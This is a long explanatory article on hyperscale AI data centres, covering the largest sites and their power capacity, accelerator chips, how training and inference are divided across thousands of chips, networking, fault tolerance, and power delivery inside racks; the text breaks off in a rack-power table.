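# Hyperscale AI data centres: computing power, energy efficiency and confidential computing for user privacy

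## What is a hyperscale AI data centre, and how large are the biggest?

A data centre is a building full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. The industry calls the largest ones "hyperscale" and the companies that run fleets of them, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, "hyperscalers". There is no agreed minimum size for a hyperscale data centre, but most data centres are much smaller. In the Uptime Institute's *2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026), which drew on 801 owners and operators, only 24% of facilities had 30 megawatts (MW) or more of computing capacity. The two largest AI sites each have more than 900 MW.

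The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or facility operator. It tracks these sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings less than 10 km apart as neighbouring. They need not share a network, so a single entry in its rankings is not always a single computer. The specialised hardware is mostly accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

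### Training and inference

These sites do two jobs, training and inference. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers called parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. Training finds good values for the parameters. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This cycle repeats over an enormous collection of text. Later training uses other signals, such as whether the model solved a problem, but the same kind of arithmetic.

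Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one of these calculations each second, the job would take about 400 million years. This covers only the final run, and AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, failed attempts and models that they never release.

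Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. A single response takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP on Ostrovsky's figures, so one training run takes about as much computing as a trillion responses. ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users by June 2026, and a thousand responses to each of them would equal the training run. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, need far more computing per request than a chat does. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that most of the chips in Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites that serves the AI company Anthropic, were already doing inference.

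A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The prompt usually includes the whole conversation so far and any documents the user attached. In the first phase of answering, called prefill, the accelerators process all the prompt's tokens together. Each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, two lists of numbers that let the model draw on that token when it processes later ones. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all those before it.

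The server keeps the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the accelerators process 1,499 tokens with the cache. They process 1,000 in prefill, which yields the first token of the answer, and one more at each of the remaining 499 steps. Without the cache, they would process 1,000 tokens, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, for a total of 624,750.

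This saving requires memory, because the cache grows with every token. Each decode step has to read the cache as well as the model's parameters, so memory speed tends to limit decode, while arithmetic speed tends to limit prefill. The cache also derives from the user's words, so protecting those words requires protecting the cache too.

### Units of computing and power

FLOP measures the size of a job. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Since accelerators differ a good deal in speed, a bare count of chips is not much use for comparing sites, and Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

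H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

To express a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the site's peak speed by that of one H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that most leading training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates the Texas site's peak at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 14 hours. A real run would take longer because jobs reach only part of a chip's peak speed and a company rarely gives a whole site to one job.

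An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, not a count of chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counts them as 300,000 H100-equivalents. The unit also leaves out memory and networking, which matter a lot for decode, the stage when a model generates its output.

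The size of a site is more often a figure for electricity. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, without cooling and power losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, relates it to the needs of the whole site:

PUE = power draw of the whole facility ÷ power draw of its computing hardware

A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached the computers. The industry average was 1.52 in 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), while large new facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. Operators normally report an average over about a year. Epoch AI focuses on capacity, so it instead uses "peak PUE", the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average because hot days require more cooling.

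A low PUE does not guarantee efficient computing. The ratio counts all power that reaches a server as useful, including power consumed by idle chips. Not all IT power goes to accelerators, either. According to Epoch AI's figures for a recent NVIDIA rack, ordinary processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment use 0.74 watts for every watt the accelerators use. At a peak PUE of 1.3, the accelerators receive about 44% of the site's power, which is consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that the chips get less than half.

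### How an AI site differs from an ordinary cloud site

AI data centres differ most plainly from ordinary ones in power per rack. A rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall, and in an ordinary data centre it commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW). NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, uses over 100 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is enough power for about 100 American homes, and it produces too much heat for fans and air conditioning to remove, so the rack needs liquid cooling. *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) found that typical racks at most operators still used less than 10 kW.

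Engineers accept the heat because the chips need to be close together. An ordinary cloud site runs many largely unrelated jobs, such as a shop's website, a firm's payroll and someone's photo backup. If one server fails, its job restarts on another and the other jobs are unaffected. A large training run is one job spread across thousands of accelerators that exchange results at every step, so a slow or broken chip can hold up all the rest. The cabling gives some idea of the traffic involved. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has enough fibre to circle the Earth 4.5 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*. Inference needs less coordination, since separate copies of a model can answer different users independently, though one copy of a large model may still need many chips.

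A cloud site rents servers to thousands of businesses at once, whereas an AI site often works for a single AI company or a handful. The millions of people who use that company's chatbot have no dealings with the site and may be far away from it. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words. Because distance adds so little delay, companies build where they can get electricity.

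### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first in its 6 November 2026 update, with about 1,037 MW of current IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis followed with about 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with about 824 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first, and left the other two figures unchanged. The table gives the later ranking.

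| Site | Current IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) |

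SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Cursor makes a programming tool. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing, because its Trainium2 chips have a lower peak speed per watt than the NVIDIA chips at Abilene.

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW. Most of these sites are in the United States. Epoch AI thinks it has found only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

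Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its IT power figures for single sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. Because the ranges largely overlap, the order of the two largest sites is a best guess.

The evidence for Abilene's capacity is stronger. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer, and eight buildings of the same size would have 824 MW. The date is less certain, because Epoch AI inferred from the pace of earlier construction that the last two buildings were running by 1 November.

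All these numbers describe capacity, the power a site could draw. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI, so the average draw for the 20.4 GW above would be roughly 12 to 16 GW.

Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest project it lists is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI also expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027, and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW, Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW in 2028.

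These figures are forecasts for sites under construction, and they change. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), one of the site's eleven planned buildings was running by mid-2026, with 369 MW, and contractors were still levelling the ground for nine of the others in May. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the whole site would be finished by September 2027, about eight months earlier than the current forecast. Sometimes the customer also changes. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft later took an adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

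### Who owns a site and who uses it

A data centre's name is a poor guide to who controls it. Stargate Abilene carries OpenAI's project name, but the infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the site. When someone's ChatGPT question is sent to Abilene, it passes through machines owned by a company with which that person has no agreement.

Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, has about 340 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI owns the chips and trained its own model, Grok 4, there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI's competitor Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. Within weeks, the site switched from running SpaceXAI's models to running Anthropic's, while SpaceXAI still owned the hardware.

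Outsiders often don't know who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent computing from hyperscalers on terms that are frequently secret. They know who uses Colossus 1 because Anthropic announced the deal. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses it and how much of it they use. The table therefore lists the users of Fairwater Atlanta only as likely.

A chatbot's operator can ordinarily read what users send, because the model has to work on unencrypted text. Encrypting the connection protects messages only on their way to the data centre. Hiding them from the operator too requires protection inside the machine, such as a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from whoever runs it.

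## How do thousands of chips work as one computer?

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer multiplies that list by large tables of parameters, called matrices, to get a new list. A leading model has too many parameters to fit on one chip and needs too much arithmetic for one chip to finish in a reasonable time. Engineers therefore spread the work over many chips, and the speed of the machine depends as much on how quickly it can move numbers as on how quickly it can multiply them.

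### Inside one accelerator

An accelerator has circuits that do little except multiply matrices. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores and Google calls them matrix multiply units. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes Google's design, a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units called a systolic array. Each unit multiplies, adds the product to a running total and passes its numbers to the next unit, so the chip doesn't have to access memory between steps. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, which is 8,192 operations per input number when n = 8,192.

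The parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, millimetres away from it and connected by thousands of fine wires. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 GB of HBM and can read all of it in 15 milliseconds (ms). The processor also has a little faster memory, SRAM, on its own silicon, but SRAM takes up much more room per bit. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes (MB) of SRAM, one 750th the capacity of its HBM.

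Chips run models faster when each number takes fewer bits. If each parameter takes 4 bits instead of 8, the same memory holds twice as many, the chip reads them twice as fast, and the multiplying circuits can be smaller. But 4-bit numbers are less precise, since each has only 16 possible values. In the usual 4-bit format, FP4, the available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, makes this usable by storing a scale factor for every block of 16 numbers. For example, with a scale factor of 0.01, the parameter 0.037 becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4 and stands for 0.04. Models tolerate such errors fairly well because the errors partly cancel out over thousands of products. Training is more sensitive to them than inference, so developers usually keep some training values in higher precision.

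According to NVIDIA's current specifications, a Rubin GPU peaks at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. By the 8-bit figure, one Rubin GPU is about 8.8 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic for inference, but labels that figure "sparse", which by convention means it includes multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. The 35 petaFLOP/s figure is "dense", meaning the hardware performs every multiplication counted, and is better for comparing chips.

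### Why prefill and decode have different limits

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a single Rubin GPU. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations in total. These take 0.011 ms at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. The chip also has to read the 100 GB of parameters from HBM, which takes 5.2 ms.

In prefill, a 10,000-token prompt needs about 114 ms of arithmetic but, ideally, only one 5.2 ms pass through the parameters, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, every new token needs another pass. With a single user, the matrix units would be idle 99.8% of the time, and the chip could not exceed about 190 tokens per second however fast its arithmetic was.

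The remedy is to serve many users together, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each of them. Arithmetic and reading take equally long when

tokens processed together = peak FLOP/s × bytes per parameter ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For a Rubin GPU, this comes to about 456. In practice, the KV cache makes that number hard to reach, because every user has a separate cache and the chip has to read them all. In an 80-layer model that stores keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the cache grows by 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 GB. Eight such conversations would nearly fill a Rubin GPU's memory, leaving little room for the model's parameters.

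Operators can move part of the cache out of the GPU's own memory. In NVIDIA's design, a fast link lets the GPU store it in up to 1.5 terabytes (TB) of the neighbouring general-purpose processor's memory. Data derived from users' conversations is then stored both on and outside the GPU.

Manufacturers have also begun to build separate hardware for decode. Amazon's Trainium3SR system runs prefill on its ordinary Trainium3 chip and decode on a new chip that relies on SRAM. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Amazon's model Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 on the combined system, which is still in limited preview. NVIDIA similarly offers racks of a low-latency inference chip, Groq 3 LPX, to work alongside its GPUs.

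### The current chips

NVIDIA sells Rubin mainly as the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of both. The memory figures for Amazon's Trainium3 come from NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Its arithmetic speed per chip is Amazon's total for a 144-chip system divided by 144.

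| Chip | Peak arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips in one scale-up network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 35 (4-bit, dense) | 288 | 19.2 | 72 | Shipping |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 (4-bit) | 216 | 6.5 | 9,600 | "Coming soon" |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 (4-bit) | 288 | 8.6 | 1,152 | "Coming soon" |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 (8-bit) | 144 | 4.9 | 144 | Generally available |

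Two of the Rubin figures are lower than those NVIDIA gave when it launched the platform, when it promised up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth between GPUs. Its current table lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s, respectively.

A TPU 8t pod has 121 exaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic, 48 times as much as an NVL72 rack (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s). But it uses 133 times as many chips, since a Rubin GPU is nearly three times as fast as a TPU 8t. The chip counts aren't a like-for-like comparison, either. A Rubin GPU contains two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, while the TPU 8t has one, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

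By the break-even formula, Google's TPU 8t must process about 480 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. The TPU 8i needs only about 290, so it is better suited to decode. Trainium3 needs about 260.

NVIDIA announced on 17 November 2026 that the NVL72 had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the platform's first-quarter sales. Google is further behind. In April, Vahdat promised general availability "later this year" in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed both chips as coming soon. Customers could instead rent the previous generation, Ironwood, in pods of 9,216 chips with 42.5 exaFLOP/s. The listing does not show whether Google already runs its own models on the new chips. On 9 November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two more members to the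 family, one of them meant for confidential inference.

Trainium3 has been generally available since December 2025 (Amazon, *Trainium3 UltraServers now available*, 2025). Its successor, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon now plans for Trainium4 to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth, with up to 1,152 chips in one scale-up network, according to 凤凰网's conference report *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon was aiming for six times the performance and four times the bandwidth.

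### Four ways to divide the work

Training needs much more memory than inference. A common method stores 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it (the gradient), a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages that steady the corrections. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB, which takes 56 Rubin GPUs to hold. Engineers divide such a model and its work in four main ways, each of which creates a different pattern of traffic between chips.

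Data parallelism copies the whole model. Each copy, which may occupy many chips, processes different text and works out its own gradients. The copies then add their gradients together and all make the same adjustment. A trillion gradients at two bytes each come to 2 TB, but the copies exchange them only once per training step. A step on a large run typically takes seconds, and the chips can start sending the first gradients while they are still computing the rest.

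Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips. With eight chips, each holds an eighth of every matrix and computes a partial result for every token. The chips have to add up these partial results, typically twice per layer, before the next part of the layer can begin. The messages are small but frequent, and the chips can do little else until they arrive, so this traffic needs the fastest links.

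Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a run of consecutive layers. The first group finishes its layers and sends the results to the second, as on an assembly line. Very little data moves: one list of numbers per token at each boundary, or 16 kilobytes (KB) for a list of 8,192 two-byte numbers. The drawback is idle time, because the last group has nothing to do at the start of a step and the first group has nothing to do in the middle, while it waits for the others. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and a batch divided into m parts, the idle share is

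(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and a batch split into 32 parts, the chips are idle 18% of the time. Splitting the batch into 128 parts reduces this to about 5%, but engineers can't always split it so finely.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips. A router picks the experts for each token, and the network carries the token's numbers to them and the results back. With eight experts per token and the same list of 8,192 numbers, the network carries about 262 KB per token in every such layer. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and the traffic pattern changes with the text. If the router sends many tokens to the same expert, that expert's chip becomes a bottleneck.

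Large training runs combine these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes how Meta trained its largest model on 16,384 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). The eight GPUs that shared each matrix sat in one server, where the links were fastest.

### Adding numbers across chips

Both tensor and data parallelism depend on an operation called all-reduce. Every chip starts with its own list of numbers and must end up with the sum of all the lists. If each chip sent its full list to all the others, the traffic per chip would grow with the number of chips.

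The ring method avoids this. Each of the N chips cuts its list into N pieces and sends data only to the next chip in a ring. In the first step, every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece. In the next step, the neighbour sends the partial sum onwards. After N − 1 steps, each chip holds the complete sum of one piece. The chips then pass the finished pieces round the ring for another N − 1 steps until all of them have everything. Each chip has made 2(N − 1) transfers of one Nth of the list, so

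data sent by each chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × message size

Each chip sends 1.75 times the message size when there are eight chips and 1.998 times when there are a thousand, so the volume per chip hardly depends on how many take part.

A worked example shows why link speed matters so much. Eight chips share an 80-layer model by tensor parallelism and produce one token for each of 32 users. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 two-byte numbers.

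- The message is 32 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 0.52 MB.
- Each chip sends 1.75 times that per all-reduce, or about 0.92 MB.
- Two all-reduces in each of 80 layers make 160, for a total of about 147 MB per decode step.

This takes 0.16 ms at 900 GB/s, the one-way speed of the links between GPUs in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin. It takes 1.5 ms at 100 GB/s, the speed of an 800-gigabit network port. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters. At one byte each, every chip has to read 8.75 GB per step, which takes a Blackwell GPU about 1.1 ms. The Blackwell links therefore add about 15% to the step time, while 800-gigabit network links would more than double it.

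This calculation leaves out delay. Each ring all-reduce with eight chips involves 14 transfers one after another, so the decode step contains 2,240 transfers. If each had a fixed delay of one microsecond, the delays would total 2.2 ms, far more than the 0.16 ms of sending. For small messages, engineers therefore prefer methods with fewer steps, such as having every chip send directly to all the others or having the network switch do the adding. These delays are also why chip makers advertise low delay as well as high bandwidth. Amazon puts the delay between chips in its Trainium3 system at just under 10 microseconds, and Google says a dedicated circuit for combining results in the TPU 8i cuts the on-chip part of the delay to a fifth.

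### Two kinds of network

An AI site has a scale-up network, which joins the chips of one rack or pod with very fast links, and a scale-out network, which joins racks or pods across a building or campus. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth, counting both directions. Engineers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up network and let pipeline and data parallelism cross the slower scale-out network.

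An NVL72 rack connects all 72 of its GPUs through a set of switches, so any GPU can reach any other. This is convenient for programmers because it hardly matters which GPU does what. This design is difficult to extend to thousands of chips because the number of switches and cables rises steeply.

Google's training pods use a layout called a 3D torus instead. The chips form a three-dimensional grid, and each one connects to its six nearest neighbours. The chips at opposite ends of each row also connect, which makes the row a ring. A ring all-reduce suits this layout because each chip sends data only to a neighbour. The design needs no packet switches between the chips, which helps Google scale a pod to 9,600 chips.

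Distant chips are the weak point. A message to the far side has to pass through many chips on the way, and each passage is a "hop". Gupta and Mugazambi work this out for 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. The worst case is halfway round each ring, so

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

That would be a problem for expert parallelism, where any chip may need to reach any other. Google therefore used a different layout, Boardfly, for the TPU 8i. It puts four chips on a board, connects eight boards directly to one another with copper cables to form a group, and connects 36 groups by optical fibre. That makes 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once, and no message needs more than seven hops. Google reports up to 50% lower delay for jobs with heavy communication. Gupta and Mugazambi say the torus is still better for ordinary training, because most of that traffic goes to neighbouring chips.

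The fibres between groups run through optical circuit switches. An ordinary network switch converts light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back to light. An optical circuit switch instead steers the beam directly from one fibre into another, without reading the packets. Google's earlier designs used tiny movable mirrors to do this. Each connection stays in place until someone changes it, which is slow by computing standards, but a job can keep the same layout for days. Operators can therefore rearrange a pod without touching a cable, for instance to bypass a broken rack.

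The scale-out network is more like a conventional one, with layers of switches and either Ethernet or a rival standard, InfiniBand. Google's newest, Virgo, has only two layers of switches and can join more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. Its total bandwidth between one half of the chips and the other is 47 petabits per second, or about 44 GB/s per chip if spread evenly. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* notes that Google's NVIDIA Vera Rubin racks run over the same network. Amazon claims its equivalent can join up to a million Trainium chips. Both chip counts are design limits, and neither company has described a single job of that size.

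### Training across several sites

When one site can't get enough electricity, a company can spread a training run over several. Distance between sites adds delay and makes bandwidth more expensive. Light takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km in fibre. If the company split each matrix between two sites that far apart, the 160 all-reduces in the earlier example would take at least 0.8 seconds for every token, which is too slow to be practical.

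Data parallelism is far easier to run across sites, because they need to exchange gradients only once per step. If two sites each held a copy of a trillion-parameter model, each would send about 2 TB per step. If a step took 10 seconds, that would require 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, and one modern optical fibre can carry many times that. A 5 ms delay is negligible in a 10-second step.

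The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes how Google trained a leading model this way, using data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, spread across more than one data centre. Google now says that its software can run more than a million TPUs as one training cluster. Since one Virgo network joins about 134,000 chips, such a cluster would need at least eight such networks. In November 2025, Microsoft described a dedicated fibre network that connects its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta for the same purpose.

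Researchers have also tried exchanging data less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), eight groups of chips trained separately for 500 steps at a time, then combined their changes. The resulting models were as good as those from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. The largest had only 400 million parameters, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. If the method works at that scale, a training run could use scattered sites linked by ordinary connections, and outsiders would find the run harder to detect.

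### When chips fail

Individual accelerators are fairly reliable, but a large run uses so many that failures are frequent. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The total is equivalent to one interruption per GPU in nearly six years. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

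The basic protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the rest of the training state. After a failure, the operator replaces the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving too rarely means repeating a lot, and saving too often wastes time on saving. John Young published a rule for the best compromise in 1974:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

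If saving the job's state takes 30 seconds and failures come every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is about five and a half minutes, and the job still loses roughly 18% of its time to saving and repeating work. If saving pauses the job for only one second, the best interval is one minute and the loss is about 3%. Operators therefore copy the state quickly into nearby memory, then write it to permanent storage while training continues.

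Restarting takes time too. If every restart took 10 minutes and failures came after every 30 minutes of work, the job would spend a quarter of its time restarting. Hardware interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Without special measures, each interruption would have delayed the run by 10 minutes or more while the system found healthy machines. Google instead dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest. Each failure then delayed the run by tens of seconds, and the run kept about 97% of its speed while the missing group recovered.

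A defective chip can occasionally produce a wrong number without stopping the training run or triggering an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In data-parallel training, the error spreads to every copy of the model at the next exchange. Google's system repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the outcomes chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware fault. That is about one corrupted step in 6,700, which engineers could easily miss without a deliberate search.

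The Gemini 2.5 report also provides one of the best public measurements of useful time. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that the developers discarded while fixing problems with the model. Roughly 89% of the time therefore went into steps that counted. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs (Wan et al., 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). The two results aren't directly comparable, because the companies define useful time differently and Google's run covered several pods in more than one data centre.

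Vahdat gives a design target of over 97% "goodput", Google's word for productive computing time, for the TPU 8t. Methods for reaching it include constantly monitoring tens of thousands of chips, automatically rerouting around faulty links, and using optical switches to reconfigure the pod around broken hardware without human help.

All these percentages refer to time. A chip that spends 97% of a run on useful work may still achieve less than half its peak speed during that time, because it often waits for memory or for other chips.

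## How is the power delivered and the heat removed?

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre ends up as heat, so a site needs a cooling system with a capacity similar to that of its power supply. The power line outside commonly carries alternating current (AC) at about 35,000 volts, but the chips need direct current (DC) at about 1 volt.

### From the substation to the chip

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes the usual route from the grid to the chip. A transformer lowers the grid voltage to 480 V in the United States, or 400 V in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails, and along heavy conductors to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to DC at about 50 V.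 Converters on the circuit boards lower the voltage again, and regulators next to the chip bring it down to about 1 V.

Many UPS systems convert AC to DC and back again, so a typical power chain can have as many as five conversion steps (Bizo, 2026, *Vendors gearing up for 800V DC adoption*, Uptime Institute). The batteries usually last several minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. Some newer designs drop the central UPS and put batteries beside the racks. These last only tens of seconds at full load, but Bizo considers that long enough for the generators to start.

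Each step loses some electricity as heat. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, worked out the losses inside a rack from manufacturers' efficiency curves. At full load, the conversion from AC to 400 V DC is 98.5% efficient, the step to 51 V is 98% efficient, and the step to 1 V is 93.6% efficient. The overall efficiency is the product:

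0.985 × 0.98 × 0.936 = 0.90

About a tenth of the power entering the rack is therefore lost before it reaches the chip, nearly two thirds of it in the last step. Such a low voltage requires very high currents. Delivering 5 kW at 1 V, for example, takes 5,000 amperes. The calculation leaves out losses in the transformer and the UPS. NVIDIA estimates that conversion, distribution and cooling together take roughly 30% of a site's power before it reaches the GPUs.

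A site can also fail to use power it has paid for. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. Each main switchboard is rated at about 3 MW and feeds a group of racks, which cannot use spare capacity on other boards. More than half of the boards had at least 160 kW to spare, while 13% had less than 50 kW. This imbalance left up to 10% of the power unused.

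Meta recovered some of it with software called Dimmer, which lets GPUs run closer to the limit. When the load on a board or panel nears 97% of its rating, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs below it. A main switchboard can run 20% over its rating for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips, so Dimmer can average the readings over seven seconds and ignore brief spikes. Dimmer raised the cluster's throughput by about 2%.

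### How much power one rack needs

Published power figures for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack differ by a factor of three, largely because they measure different things. Cooling and wiring should be sized for 227 kW, the maximum design power in NVIDIA's planning documentation. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same figure. NVIDIA cautions that design power does not predict how much a real job draws.

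*800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, gives a higher number, 330 kW, which is the most the rack's power equipment can supply. The lower numbers come from inference tests in which NVIDIA reserved 136 kW per rack, or 101 kW with software that moves unused power between racks.

| System with 72 GPUs | Power (kW) | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, Meta's two-rack version | 98 | Reserved, with each GPU limited to 960 W | Ardestani and colleagues |
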